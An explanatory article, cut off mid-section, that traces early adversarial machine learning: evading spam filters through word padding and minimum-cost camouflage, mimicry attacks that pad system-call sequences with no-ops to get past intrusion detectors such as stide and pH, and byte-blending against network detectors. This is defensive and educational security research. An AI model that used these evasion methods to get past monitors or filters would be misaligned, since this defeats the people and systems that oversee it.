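# Attacker models in early adversarial machine learning (2004 to 2013) and the later move to norm-bounded perturbations

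## Learned filters, their errors and the people who attack them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how systems that learn from data behave when somebody is trying to make them fail. It grew out of computer security. Between 2004 and 2013 most of its research dealt with spam filters, intrusion detectors (programs that watch a computer or network for break-ins) and detectors of malicious software. Researchers described attackers by what they wanted, what they could influence and the penalty they incurred for each change to a message or program. After 2013 attention moved to programs that recognise images, and most of the later work replaced that description with the single rule that the attacker may change a given input by at most a fixed distance. Both descriptions rely on the same few ideas about how a filter learns, how it errs and how to measure a change to its input.

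### How a filter learns from examples

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes, in security usually just two, harmful and harmless. Nobody writes the sorting rule by hand. The developer collects examples that already carry the right label, such as messages that users have marked as spam or as legitimate, and a learning algorithm searches a family of possible rules for the one that does best on them. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, write a common form of this search as choosing the rule f that minimises

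Σ L(y, f(x)) + λ·ρ(f)

Here x is an example, y is its true label, and L is the penalty for a wrong answer, summed over all the examples. The term ρ(f) grows with the complexity of the rule, and λ sets how much that complexity counts. Without the second term, the algorithm might memorise its examples and do badly on new ones.

The algorithm works on a list of features, numbers that describe the message. In a spam filter, most features stand for words, with a 1 if the word appears and a 0 if it does not. The lists get long. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek used 500,000 messages labelled by Hotmail volunteers and still had almost 290,000 features after dropping those that occurred fewer than ten times.

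The most popular spam filter of the time was naive Bayes. It estimates how often each feature turns up in spam and how often in legitimate mail, and it treats the features as independent of one another within each kind of mail, which is the naive part. The score of a message is then a sum:

score = log [P(spam) / P(legit)] + Σ log [P(Xᵢ | spam) / P(Xᵢ | legit)]

The first term reflects how common spam is overall. Each term in the sum is the contribution of one feature Xᵢ, positive if the feature is more common in spam and negative if it is more common in legitimate mail. If the total exceeds a threshold, the filter blocks the message. A rule that compares a weighted sum with a threshold is called a linear classifier. The widely used SpamAssassin filter also relies on one, according to *On Security and Sparsity of Linear Classifiers for Adversarial Settings* (2017). SpamBayes, another filter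 of the period, combines its word scores with a statistical test instead of a plain sum and has two thresholds, so it can also mark a message "unsure".

A toy filter with eight words is enough to explain most attacks on such systems. Its threshold is 0, and only words that appear in the message affect its score.

| Word | Score | Word | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cheap | +2.0 | meeting | −1.5 |
| watches | +1.5 | thesis | −1.2 |
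| order | +0.5 | regards | −0.7 |
| affordable | +0.3 | schedule | −0.7 |

The message "order cheap watches" scores 0.5 + 2.0 + 1.5 = 4.0, and the filter blocks it. "Meeting schedule regards" scores −2.9 and gets through. If the scores are natural logarithms, as in naive Bayes, then "cheap" is about 7.4 times as common in spam as in legitimate mail. Assuming that half of all mail is spam, a total of 4.0 means the odds that the message is spam are roughly 55 to 1.

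### Two kinds of error

A false positive is a harmless input that the classifier treats as harmful, and a false negative is a harmful input that it treats as harmless. The toy filter makes both errors even when no one is attacking it. When a colleague looking for an inexpensive room writes "cheap meeting", the message scores +0.5 and the filter blocks it. When a firm selling ready-made essays writes "affordable thesis", the message scores −0.9 and the filter lets it through. Raising the threshold to 1 would let the colleague's message through, but it would also admit "order affordable pills", which scores 0.8 because the filter has no score for "pills". Unless the scores improve, moving the threshold to reduce one kind of error increases the other.

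A mail filter's two kinds of error do very different harm. In *"In vivo" spam filtering*, Fawcett describes a false negative as a slight irritation, since the user sees one more unwanted message. A false positive can mean that an important message disappears without a trace. Even if the filter only moves suspected spam to a folder, a few misplaced messages are enough to make the user start reading that folder again, so the filter saves no work.

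Nobody could say precisely how much worse a false positive is than a missed spam message. Fawcett reports that one developer counted every word in his legitimate mail twice, one research group blocked a message only if its computed probability of being spam exceeded 0.999, and another group tried cost ratios of 1, 10 and 100. These choices matter a good deal. A probability of 0.999 corresponds to a score of about 6.9 in the toy filter, a threshold that would let even "order cheap watches" through. Fawcett thought that only the person who reads the mail knows how much each kind of error matters, so researchers should test a filter over a range of error costs.

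This uncertainty also affects the experiments on attacks. Lowd and Meek compared their filters at a false positive rate of 10%. They conceded that this may sound excessive, but attributed part of it to volunteers mislabelling messages. Barreno and colleagues consider the same rate high enough to make a spam filter unusable.

An attacker can benefit from either error. Spammers and virus writers want false negatives. Barreno and colleagues also imagine an unscrupulous merchant who wants false positives, so that a security system mistakes a competitor's customers for intruders and shuts them out.

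### Signatures and anomalies

Intrusion detectors make the same two kinds of error, but they come in two designs that fail in different ways. *Intrusion Detection Systems* (Bace and Mell, 2001), a guide for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), identified these designs as the most common approaches.

A signature-based detector, also called a misuse detector, compares activity with patterns from known attacks. Scarfone and Mell (2007), in *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, give the example of an e-mail with the subject "Free pictures!" and an attachment called "freepics.exe", both typical of one known piece of malware. The method is simple and very effective against known attacks. But if the attacker renames the file "freepics2.exe", a signature for the old name no longer matches.

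An anomaly-based detector instead builds a profile of normal activity over a training period, usually days and sometimes weeks, and raises an alarm when current activity departs from that profile. For instance, the profile might record that web traffic takes up 13% of a network's bandwidth during working hours. If that share jumps, the detector alerts the administrator, whether or not anyone has seen that particular attack before. This is the most natural place to use machine learning, because the profile is a statistical model that an algorithm fits to ordinary traffic.

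The weakness of anomaly detection is false alarms. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2014) point out in *Security Evaluation of Support Vector Machines in Adversarial Environments* that it assumes all unusual traffic is hostile, when plenty of it is innocent. Because attacks are rare, even a low error rate can make most alarms false. Suppose a network carries a million connections a day, of which 100 are attacks, and the detector catches every attack but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It then raises 10,099 alarms a day, of which 9,999 are false. The problem has lasted. *Defending Retrieval-Augmented Intrusion Detection Against Knowledge Poisoning and Prompt Injection* (2026) still sorts detectors into misuse-based, anomaly-based and hybrid ones, and lists thousands of daily false alarms at a 1% error rate among the reasons many systems are unusable in practice.

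To evade a signature, an attack has to look different from earlier attacks, whereas evading an anomaly detector usually takes more effort because the attack has to look like normal activity. If the detector keeps updating its profile of normal activity, an attacker can also change that profile. Scarfone and Mell describe an attacker who starts with small amounts of malicious activity and increases them so gradually that the detector comes to treat them as normal.

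### The assumption that an adversary breaks

A developer trains a classifier on past examples and then uses it on new inputs. This makes sense if both come from the same probability distribution, which loosely means that the same kinds of message keep arriving in the same proportions. Researchers call this assumption stationarity. It lets a developer use the error on labelled examples to estimate the error on future mail. Biggio and colleagues note that cross-validation, the routine test of holding back part of the labelled data and counting the classifier's mistakes on it, depends on the same assumption.

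Real mail changes over time even when nobody is trying to harm a filter. Fawcett examined one month of one person's mail and found that the daily share of spam ranged from 32% to 90%. The topics of spam change too. In April 2003, large numbers of spam messages advertised playing cards with pictures of "Iraq's Most Wanted", and soon afterwards the words peculiar to that campaign had lost most of their value as signs of spam.

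Retraining can partly correct this kind of drift, but an adversary chooses inputs with the filter in mind. When filters began to look for "viagra", spammers wrote "v.ia.g.ra" or put invisible HTML comments in the middle of words. The recipient could still read the message, but the filter received features that it had never connected with spam. The average error on old mail is a poor guide to how well a filter will handle such attacks. A type of spam that makes up one message in ten thousand hardly affects the measured error rate, even if the filter misses it every time. Once a spammer discovers that it gets through, it can become most of the spam that people receive. An attacker who can slip messages into the training data can also change what the filter learns.

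### Whom the filter has to withstand

It follows that "is this filter secure?" has no answer until someone specifies the attacker. A threat model does that. It states the attacker's goals, knowledge, capabilities and limits, and one judges the system against that statement. (The limits include cost, to which the early literature gave a lot of attention.)

The attacker's goal might be to get one particular advertisement delivered, or to cause so many false alarms that the owner switches the detector off. Biggio and colleagues divide the attacker's knowledge into knowledge of the training data, the features, the learning algorithm, the learned parameters (the eight scores in the toy filter) and any feedback from the running system, such as whether a test message arrived.

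Researchers must judge how much knowledge to grant the attacker. Assuming that the attacker knows everything may be unrealistic, but it shows how badly the classifier can do in the worst case. Results look better when the attacker is assumed to know little, but they hold only as long as the details hidden from the attacker stay secret. Barreno and colleagues follow the custom in computer security and prefer to overestimate the attacker.

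Capability describes whether the attacker can alter the training data or only the inputs to a trained classifier, how many examples they can alter, and which features of each. Later taxonomies of attacks build on the division between altering training data and altering inputs. The application also restricts what the attacker can change. A spammer can write anything in the body of a message but has less control over its headers. Someone who rewrites an intrusion to hide it must produce a program that still runs and still breaks in.

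Cost is what the attacker loses by making the change. A disguised advertisement may sell fewer watches, and a longer one takes more bandwidth to send. The history of image spam, as Biggio and colleagues describe it, shows how this can matter. In 2006 spammers began to put their text into images, where text filters could not read it. Filter designers responded with software that extracts text from images, spammers added visual noise to defeat it, and researchers then trained classifiers on the look of the images. Volumes later fell. The reason is open to debate, and the new classifiers may have contributed, but images also took more time to produce and more bandwidth to deliver, which limited how many a spammer could send. If that limit explains even part of the fall, a defence can work without stopping every message, provided it makes each one expensive enough relative to what the spammer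 earns from it.

A complete threat model for the toy filter might describe a spammer who wants to deliver an advertisement for watches. She does not know the scores, but she can send test messages to her own account. She can choose the words of her message but cannot influence the training data. Every word she swaps or adds makes the advertisement a little less persuasive. The same filter may perform quite differently if any of these assumptions changes, for example if she has the table of scores.

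### Measuring the size of a change

Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* (2005) measures the attacker's changes from a version of the input called the base instance, and assigns a numerical cost to each unit of change in each feature. If that cost is the same for every feature, the total cost is a distance from the base instance. A norm measures such distances by turning a list of changes into a single number for their overall size.

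Take three numbers, perhaps the brightness of three pixels, and change them from (10, 20, 30) to (13, 16, 30). The change is (3, −4, 0). Four norms matter for the literature on attacks:

| Norm | What it measures | Value for (3, −4, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| l0 | number of features changed | 2 |
| l1 | sum of the changes, ignoring signs | 3 + 4 + 0 = 7 |
| l2 | Euclidean (straight-line) length | √(9 + 16 + 0) = 5 |
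| l∞ ("l-infinity") | largest single change | 4 |

l0 is not strictly a norm, because doubling every change leaves the number of changed features the same, but researchers call it one anyway. The l1 norm is Lowd and Meek's cost function with every weight set to 1.

Which of two changes counts as larger depends on the norm. If all three pixels become brighter by 2, the change is (2, 2, 2), with an l0 of 3, an l1 of 6, an l2 of about 3.5 and an l∞ of 2. This change is larger than the first one by l0 but smaller by the other three measures. A norm-bounded attacker may make any change δ whose size stays within a fixed budget ε, written ‖δ‖ ≤ ε. With the l∞ norm, the attacker may alter every pixel at once as long as no pixel changes by more than ε. *Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) used this norm in a study of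 handwritten digits.

This scheme suits words less well than pixels. If the spammer replaces "cheap" with "affordable" in "order cheap watches", one feature of the toy filter goes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The change has an l0 of 2, an l1 of 2, an l2 of about 1.4 and an l∞ of 1. If she replaces "watches" with "meeting" instead, all four values are the same, but the message no longer advertises what she sells. Weighting each word separately can capture this difference, because she can give the loss of "watches" a much higher weight than the loss of "cheap".

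## Mimicry attacks on intrusion detectors, 2002 to 2006

A mimicry attack is an intrusion rewritten to look normal to an anomaly detector. In 2002 two groups worked out systematic ways to build such attacks against detectors that monitor individual programs, and neither group used a distance or a norm. Their work came before most of the research on evading spam filters.

### Detectors that learn sequences of system calls

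To open a file or send data over a network, a program must make a request to the operating system, known as a system call. In the 1990s Stephanie Forrest and her colleagues at the University of New Mexico proposed using the order of these calls to tell whether a program was behaving normally. They took the idea from the immune system, which distinguishes the body's own cells from foreign ones.

Their best-known detector is stide, short for "sequence time-delay embedding". During training, stide slides a window of fixed length along a record of normal runs and stores each sequence of calls in a database. In use, it slides the same window along the program's new calls and looks for an exact match for each sequence in the database. It counts the sequences without a match over a recent stretch, perhaps the last 20 windows, as a measure of how abnormal the program's behaviour is.

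A later system, pH ("process homeostasis"), uses a window of six calls and also slows suspicious programs. It delays each call by 2ᵐ units of time, where m is the number of mismatched windows among the last 128 calls, so ten mismatches produce a delay of 1,024 units. To save space, pH stores pairs of calls and the distance between them instead of whole sequences, which makes it slightly more permissive than stide.

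An invented server, monitored with a window of three calls, illustrates the weakness of this design. In one normal run, the server opens its settings file, reads it, writes a line to a log and closes the file. In another, it accepts a connection, reads the request, writes a line to the log and sends a reply. The detector's database then holds four sequences: open–read–write, read–write–close, accept–read–write and read–write–send.

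Suppose an intruder takes control of the server and wants to open a private file, read it and send the contents out. Doing this directly sets off the alarm. But the intruder can add a write to a file that is not open between the read and the send. The write fails and changes nothing, yet the detector records it like any other call.

| Attack | Windows of three calls | In the database? |
|---|---|---|
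| open, read, send | open–read–send | no |
| open, read, write, send | open–read–write | yes, from the first run |
| | read–write–send | yes, from the second run |

The four calls of the second attack never occur in that order in a normal run, but every shorter sequence within the attack does, so a detector with a window of three calls misses it. The original attack contained a two-call sequence (read–send) that never occurs in normal runs, so even a window of two would have caught it.

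A window of four would catch the rewritten attack too, but the intruder could look for a version whose shortest unseen sequence is five calls long. Lengthening the window can also add false alarms on innocent runs, but cannot remove any. Every unseen sequence of three calls lies inside an unseen sequence of four, and some sequences of four are unseen even though all the shorter sequences within them have been seen before.

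Forrest's group had found by experiment that stide needed a window of at least six calls to detect something abnormal in all of their recorded attacks, and other researchers adopted the number without knowing why it worked. Tan and Maxion, in *Why 6?* (2002), repeated the experiments and traced the number to a single recorded attack on the mail program sendmail, in which the shortest unseen sequence happened to be six calls long. They called such a sequence, which is absent from the training data although all its shorter subsequences are present, a minimal foreign sequence. The minimum of six was thus a property of one data set, and another team had used different data and found that a window of two worked just as well. More importantly for security, nobody had designed the attacks in Forrest's data to evade stide, so they could not be used to determine what window would stop an attacker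 who was trying to.

### Rewriting two known exploits

Tan, Killourhy and Maxion (2002) used this blind spot to develop a method of attack in *Undermining an Anomaly-Based Intrusion Detection System Using Common Exploits*. They started with existing exploits (programs that take advantage of a security flaw) for two standard Unix tools: passwd, which changes a user's password, and traceroute, which shows the path that data takes across a network. Both tools run with full administrator privileges, so intruders want to control them, and stide's designers wanted to monitor such programs for the same reason.

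The researchers modified each exploit to achieve the same goal through different system calls. In the new versions, the shortest sequence of calls absent from stide's training data was longer than its window, so stide did not detect them. The experiment covered only two exploits and one detector, but the exploits were common. Researchers already usually tested new detectors on attacks then in circulation, and this experiment showed that a good score on such a test is weak evidence that a detector will catch an attacker who has studied it.

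### Searching for an undetected equivalent

Rewriting an exploit by hand can show that one attack evades a detector, but if the attempt fails, it is unclear whether the detector is sound or the attacker has not looked hard enough. In *Mimicry Attacks on Host-Based Intrusion Detection Systems*, Wagner and Soto (2002) replaced manual rewriting with a search that a computer can do.

Wagner and Soto assumed that the attacker knows how the detector works, since the code of a widely used detector would leak sooner or later. They also assumed that the attacker knows most of the database of normal behaviour, because the same software behaves much the same way on similar machines. The attacker can collect the databases of several such machines and keep only the sequences that all of them share. Finally, they assumed that the attacker can take control of the program without making any unusual system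 calls, because a buffer overrun, a common way of breaking in, redirects a program without calling the operating system.

With that settled, the problem comes down to two sets. A is the set of all series of system calls that the detector accepts without an alarm. M is the set of all series that achieve the attacker's purpose. An undetected attack exists exactly when the two sets have a member in common:

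A ∩ M ≠ ∅

M is large because the attacker can pad an attack with "no-ops", calls that have no effect on its success. The failed write in the example above is one. Wagner and Soto found that almost any call can serve as a no-op if the attacker gives it an invalid argument, such as the name of a file that does not exist. They found only a handful of exceptions, among them the call that ends the program. For the attack on the invented server, M can be written as a pattern:

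N\* open N\* read N\* send N\*

where N\* stands for any number of no-ops, including none.

Wagner and Soto searched for a common member by representing each set as a finite automaton, a machine with a limited number of states that changes state with each call. A detector with a window of six needs only the previous five calls to check the next one, so those five calls are its state. (In the invented server, the state would be the last two calls. After open–read, the database allows a write but no send.) The automaton for M tracks how many of the necessary calls the attacker has already made. The search runs both automata together to find a sequence of calls that completes the attack without raising an alarm. It starts from the last five calls before the break-in because windows that include calls from both before and after the break-in must also match. The example leaves out this complication.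 In Wagner and Soto's tests, the search took less than a second.

They tried it on pH, the only detector of this kind they could find with working source code. They trained pH for two days on hundreds of large downloads from wuftpd, a file server, and chose a published wuftpd exploit more or less at random. pH detected the original exploit. The search then found nothing, because three of the calls that the exploit needed never appeared in the normal database and padding could not hide them.

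Wagner and Soto got around this by changing the attack's goal. The original exploit opened an interactive session in which the intruder could type commands. They reasoned that an intruder might be just as satisfied with adding a secret administrator account to the password file, which did not require any of the three calls. The search then found an undetected version with more than 130 calls, only eight of which carry out the attack. The original exploit made 15 calls. They checked the new version against stide, which is stricter than pH, and got no mismatches. Making the detector more sensitive to occasional mismatches would therefore not have helped.

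This is good evidence that the weakness is real, but weaker evidence of how dangerous it is in practice. Wagner and Soto never turned the sequence into a working exploit or ran it against a machine that pH protected. They tested one exploit, one server program and one configuration, and did not measure how accurately an attacker could predict the database on someone else's machine. The attack also assumes a silent break-in, which is not always possible. The failed first search shows a limit of the method as a security test, since an empty result covers only the purposes and rewrites that someone thought to include in M.

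They advised designers to keep the database of normal behaviour as small and precise as possible, and to record more about each system call. Most detectors ignored a call's arguments, so opening a harmless library looked the same as opening the password file. They also ignored whether the call had succeeded, which made no-ops easy to produce.

Some later detectors also checked the program counter, which shows where in the program a call comes from, and the call stack, which lists the functions in progress at the time. In principle, this exposes calls from code the intruder has injected. *Automating Mimicry Attacks Using Static Binary Analysis* presented a way around these checks, so the intruder again only had to find a sequence of calls that the detector would accept.

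### Matching the bytes of normal traffic

Detectors that watch the network can examine the bytes in each packet, but not system calls. Intruders already had tools that encoded each copy of an attack differently, so no fixed signature would match. An anomaly detector can still catch these polymorphic attacks, because encoded data can look quite unlike a web request. One such detector, PAYL, learns how often each of the 256 possible byte values occurs in normal traffic and flags packets whose byte frequencies differ too much from normal.

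In 2006, *Polymorphic Blending Attacks* showed, using PAYL as a case study, that an attacker can evade this check too. The attacker encodes the attack so that its byte frequencies match those of normal traffic. Suppose that normal packets consist of 50% a, 30% b and 20% c, and that the attack contains four x's, three y's and one z. The attacker replaces x with a, y with b and z with c, then adds one more a and one more c as padding. The result has five a's, three b's and two c's, which are the normal proportions. A short decoder sent with the attack removes the padding and restores the original on the target machine.

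Evasion is harder with real packets. The decoder has to run as it stands, so the attacker cannot encode it in the same way, and its bytes count towards the total. Room for padding is also limited. The paper analyses how hard evasion is under different circumstances and shows that it is feasible against PAYL.

Single-byte frequencies don't capture the order of the bytes, which gives the attacker much of the freedom to rearrange and pad. Anagram, another network detector from 2006, therefore uses longer n-grams (runs of n consecutive bytes). It records which runs occur in normal traffic and scores a packet by the share of its runs that are new. There are only 256 possible single bytes but about 1.1 trillion possible runs of five, and ordinary traffic contains a tiny fraction of them. To blend in, an attack must consist largely of familiar runs and still work as a program. This is much harder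 than matching byte frequencies, although Wagner and Soto had already solved the same kind of problem for system calls.

Anagram's second defence against mimicry was to randomise the features. The detector secretly chooses at random which parts of a packet to examine together. Even an attacker who knows the normal traffic perfectly cannot tell where to put the padding, because padding that makes the whole packet look normal may leave one of the parts looking strange. This makes evasion harder but not impossible. The defender now has to keep the random choice secret. Wagner and Soto had assumed that the method and most of the database would become known, but the random choice, like a password, can differ on every machine and be replaced if it leaks.

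### The attack has to keep working

In all of this research, the attacker may write any program that still does the intended harm on the target machine. The definition of M states this requirement directly and doesn't favor programs close to the original exploit, though the exploit is a convenient place to start. Wagner and Soto's undetected version is about nine times as long as the original, and a limit of, say, 20 added calls would have excluded it. A real intruder has no reason to follow such a limit. Length matters only where the machine restricts it, for example if the flaw leaves room for only a small amount of injected code.

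Even a small change can make an attack useless. One wrong byte in a decoder can stop the attack from running, just as one badly chosen word can ruin a spammer's advertisement. Distance from the original therefore does not determine whether an attack is useful to the intruder. Good-word attacks on spam filters also use harmless padding, and later attacks on real malware files likewise have to keep the program working.

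M cannot represent one successful attack as worth more than another, because a series of calls either achieves the attacker's purpose or does not. When Wagner and Soto replaced the interactive session with a secret account, they had to assume that the attacker would be "just as happy" with it. An intruder who wanted to look around the machine at once might have preferred the session.

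## The spammer who weighs cost against gain, 2004

Unlike the intruder in Wagner and Soto's model, a spammer can succeed to different degrees, because a change that helps an advertisement get past the filter can also make it sell less. In *Adversarial Classification* (2004), Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues put both effects on one numerical scale, worked out what a spammer would do if she always chose the most profitable option, and designed a filter around that prediction. The survey *Wild Patterns* (2017) dates the start of adversarial machine learning to this paper.

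The practical motivation was that filters got worse after release as spammers learned to beat them, and developers kept rebuilding them by hand. Existing methods for handling drift did not solve this problem because they did not account for how the filter itself changed the mail spammers sent.

### Utilities and costs

The model is a game between two players, the classifier and the adversary (here, the spammer). The spammer can alter her own messages but not legitimate mail, and she wants only false negatives. Each player assigns a utility, a number for how good the result is, to every combination of verdict and true class. The spammer also pays W(x, x′) for changing message x into x′, which is the sum of the costs of the changes to individual features. If A(x) is the message she sends in place of x, and C gives the filter's verdict, her expected utility is

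U_A = Σ P(x, y) · [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

The sum covers every possible message x with true class y, and P(x, y) is the probability of that combination. Her expected utility is therefore what the verdicts are worth to her on average, minus what she pays for her changes. The classifier's has the same form:

U_C = Σ P(x, y) · [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − Σ Vᵢ]

Here Vᵢ is the cost of measuring feature i, and the inner sum covers only the features that the classifier uses. Checking a message for words takes almost no effort, so the spam experiments did not test this term. The term would matter more in fields such as counter-terrorism, where collecting one more piece of information can require many staff and intrude on the privacy of millions of people.

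The players have separate utilities, so one player's loss need not be the other's gain. If a spammer spoils her own sales pitch to get past the filter, she is worse off, but the filter's owner gains nothing from the damage.

Game theorists would normally look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing only their own. Dalvi and colleagues state that one always exists if every possible change either costs one unit or is impossible. In general, however, finding one is infeasible. Even the toy filter's eight words allow 256 messages, and there are 2²⁵⁶ ways to sort those into spam and legitimate mail, a number with 78 digits. An equilibrium strategy also relies on the assumption that the opponent plays perfectly, and real spammers do not.

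Dalvi and colleagues therefore have the players take turns. The developer trains a filter as if nobody were interfering, the spammer finds her best response to it, and the developer then finds the best response to hers. The 2020 review *Adversarial Machine Learning* calls this a "forward myopic version" of the game. Later work, such as *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (2016), returned to computing equilibria.

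### The cheapest disguise

The first filter in this sequence is naive Bayes, and the spammer knows its scores. She starts from the gap, the amount by which her message exceeds the threshold. For "order cheap watches" in the toy filter, the gap is 4.0. She then looks for the cheapest set of changes that lowers the score by at least that much. Dalvi and colleagues call the resulting message the minimum cost camouflage, or MCC(x), and write the search as an integer program, an optimisation problem whose unknowns must be whole numbers:

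minimise Σ Wᵢ(xᵢ, x′ᵢ) · δ(i, x′ᵢ)

subject to Σ ΔLO(i, x′ᵢ) · δ(i, x′ᵢ) ≥ gap(x)

The unknown δ(i, x′ᵢ) is 1 if the spammer changes feature i to the value x′ᵢ, and 0 otherwise. She can give each feature at most one new value. ΔLO is how much the change lowers the score ("LO" stands for log odds).

Suppose that adding a good word, one that the filter treats as evidence of legitimate mail, costs the spammer 1, and that replacing "cheap" with the weaker "affordable" costs 1.5. If she can make no other changes, these are her options:

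| Edit | Score falls by | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| replace "cheap" with "affordable" | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| add "meeting" | 1.5 | 1 |
| add "thesis" | 1.2 | 1 |
| add "regards" | 0.7 | 1 |
| add "schedule" | 0.7 | 1 |

Adding all four good words costs 4 and lowers the score by 4.1, which is enough to get through. But replacing "cheap" with "affordable" and adding "meeting" and "thesis" costs only 3.5 and lowers the score by 4.4. No combination that costs less lowers the score by 4.0 or more, so the minimum cost camouflage is "order affordable watches meeting thesis", with a score of −0.4.

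Whether she uses it depends on her gain, ΔU_A, the difference in utility between a delivered message and a blocked one:

A(x) = MCC(x) if the filter blocks x and W(x, MCC(x)) < ΔU_A; otherwise A(x) = x

A spammer who gains 20 from a delivered message sends the disguised version and is 16.5 better off. A spammer who gains only 3 would lose 0.5 by disguising the message, so she sends it unchanged and the filter blocks it. The filter is secure against only the second spammer, although both know its scores and can make the same edits.

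If retraining changed the weight of "meeting" from −1.5 to −1.0, the same three edits would narrowly fail to get the message past the filter, and the lowest-cost edits that worked would cost 4.5. That would stop a spammer who gains 4 but not one who gains 20.

Finding the lowest-cost disguise is a version of the knapsack problem, in which someone chooses items to pack by weighing their value against the space they take up. No known method solves every large case quickly. Starting with the change that lowers the score most per unit of cost can lead to a higher total cost than necessary. Suppose that a message containing "cheap" scores only 1.6. Adding "meeting" is the best first change by that measure, but the reduction falls 0.1 short, so the spammer has to add a second word, for a total cost of 2. Replacing "cheap" would have been enough on its own, at a cost of 1.5.

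Dalvi and colleagues solve the problem by rounding the scores to whole units and using dynamic programming, a technique that solves smaller versions of a problem and reuses the answers. In tenths of a point, the gap for "order cheap watches" is 40. Consider the choice of whether to add "schedule":

- Without "schedule", the other four edits have to remove all 40 units, and the cheapest way to do that costs 3.5.
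- With "schedule", which removes 7 units, the other edits have to remove only 33. The cheapest way to do that is to add "meeting", "thesis" and "regards" for 3, which makes 4 in total.

The spammer therefore leaves "schedule" out. The algorithm finds the figures 3.5 and 3 in the same way, each time with one fewer edit to consider. The number of steps grows with the gap multiplied by the number of possible edits. With 1,000 possible edits and a gap of 40, the algorithm takes about 40,000 steps, whereas checking every combination would take about 10³⁰¹. Rounding makes the answer approximate, but smaller units make it as precise as needed.

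Sometimes the spammer doesn't need to search. If she gains 2, she has to remove 4.0 points at a cost of less than 2, which takes more than two points per unit of cost. The best edit in the table removes only 1.5 points per unit, so no disguise is worth its cost.

### Working back to the original message

The developer's reply is to work out which original messages a spammer could have turned into the one that arrived. Legitimate mail is the same as before, and so is the overall share of spam. The spammer has changed only how often each particular message appears among the spam. The new probability is

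P_A(x′ | spam) = Σ P(x | spam) + I(x′) · P(x′ | spam)

The sum covers every other message x that the spammer would disguise as x′. The last term covers spam that was x′ originally. I(x′) is 1 if she would send x′ unaltered, either because the plain filter lets it through or because disguising it would cost too much, and 0 otherwise.

The invented frequencies below show the effect, assuming that half of all mail is spam and that every spammer gains 20 from a delivered message. They are consistent with the toy filter's scores, which correspond to odds of spam of about 55 to 1 for the first message and 2 to 3 for the second.

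| Message | Per million legitimate messages | Per million spam messages, as written | Per million spam messages, as sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| order cheap watches | 10 | 550 | 0 |
| order affordable watches meeting thesis | 3 | 2 | 552 |

The plain filter lets the second message through because it appears slightly more often in legitimate mail than in spam as written. The adversary-aware filter uses the last column, where the odds are 184 to 1, and blocks it. It lets "order cheap watches" through because no spammer in the model would send that message undisguised.

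The table leaves out six other originals, such as "Order affordable watches", that already contain one or two of the three edits. Their lowest-cost disguise is also the five-word message. Dalvi and colleagues prove that this holds in general, provided that changing a feature directly never costs more than changing it in two steps. The filter therefore doesn't have to check every possible original. It can undo one edit at a time, see which of the results the spammer would turn back into the message it received, and then consider only combinations of those edits. In the experiments, counting only the originals one edit away worked well, even though it underestimates how common the message is in spam.

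### Results on two collections of mail

Dalvi and colleagues tested the idea on two collections of mail. Androutsopoulos, Paliouras and colleagues (2000) had assembled the first, Ling-Spam, for *Learning to Filter Spam E-Mail*, using 2,412 messages from a mailing list for linguists and 481 spam messages that one of the group had received. They warned that the legitimate messages were more specialised than most people's mail, although these included job advertisements, software announcements and some angry replies. The second, Email-Data, had 789 spam messages and 642 legitimate messages about conferences and jobs.

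The spammer gained 20 from each delivered message and could edit it in one of three ways:

- **Added words:** each new word cost 1, so she could afford about 20.
- **Added length:** each new character cost 0.1, as if she paid for the amount of data sent, so she could afford about 200 characters.
- **Synonyms:** she could replace a word only with a synonym from WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words by meaning, at a cost of 1 per word.

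The filter scored 1 for a correct decision, −1 for missing a spam message, and −10, −100 or −1,000 for blocking a legitimate one. With a penalty of 10 for blocking legitimate mail, it should block a message only if the odds of spam exceed 5.5 to 1, and with a penalty of 1,000 only if they exceed about 500 to 1. Androutsopoulos and colleagues explain that the right ratio between the penalties for blocking legitimate mail and missing spam depends on what happens to blocked mail. They considered a ratio of 999 reasonable for a filter that deletes it and 9 for one that returns it and asks the sender to try another address.

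The table gives the errors on Ling-Spam as missed spam / blocked legitimate messages.

| Filter and attack | Penalty 10 | Penalty 100 | Penalty 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, no attack | 94 / 2 | 124 / 1 | 165 / 1 |
| Naive Bayes, added words | 481 / 2 | 481 / 1 | 481 / 1 |
| Aware filter, added words | 93 / 0 | 123 / 0 | 164 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes, added length | 477 / 2 | 477 / 1 | 477 / 1 |
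| Aware filter, added length | 94 / 0 | 124 / 0 | 165 / 0 |
| Naive Bayes, synonyms | 408 / 2 | 413 / 1 | 414 / 1 |
| Aware filter, synonyms | 164 / 1 | 196 / 0 | 229 / 0 |

At a penalty of 10, naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after the spammer added words. The aware filter reduced that to 93. The return to almost exactly the old level makes sense because the spammer in this model doesn't change messages that already get through. The aware filter can detect the messages she altered, but it has no new information about the spam that naive Bayes was already missing.

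Synonym substitution was harder for both the spammer and the filter. The spammer had fewer options and failed to disguise 73 messages well enough to fool naive Bayes. But the adversary-aware filter still missed 164 messages, compared with 94 missed before the attack.

The small reduction in false positives can matter more than the extra spam caught, depending on the penalty for blocking a legitimate message. At a penalty of 10, nearly all the aware filter's advantage over naive Bayes under the added-words attack comes from catching spam. At 1,000, the counts imply that about three-fifths of the advantage comes from a single legitimate message that naive Bayes blocked and the aware filter did not. One message is weak evidence for a claim about false positives, since even a filter that wrongly blocked one legitimate message in 800 would have about a 5% chance of blocking none of 2,412.

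On Email-Data, where more than half of the messages were spam, the attack made naive Bayes's average utility negative. The aware filter again caught a large share of the spam. Dalvi and colleagues also trained both filters on Ling-Spam and tested them on Email-Data to imitate ordinary changes in mail over time. The results were only slightly worse.

These results depend on the gain of 20 and the cost of 1 per word, which Dalvi and colleagues chose without measuring how 20 irrelevant words affect the sales of a real advertisement. If recipients ignore the extra words, the true cost is lower and the spammer can add more. If the words make the message look absurd, some of the disguised messages would not have been worth sending.

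### When the game repeats

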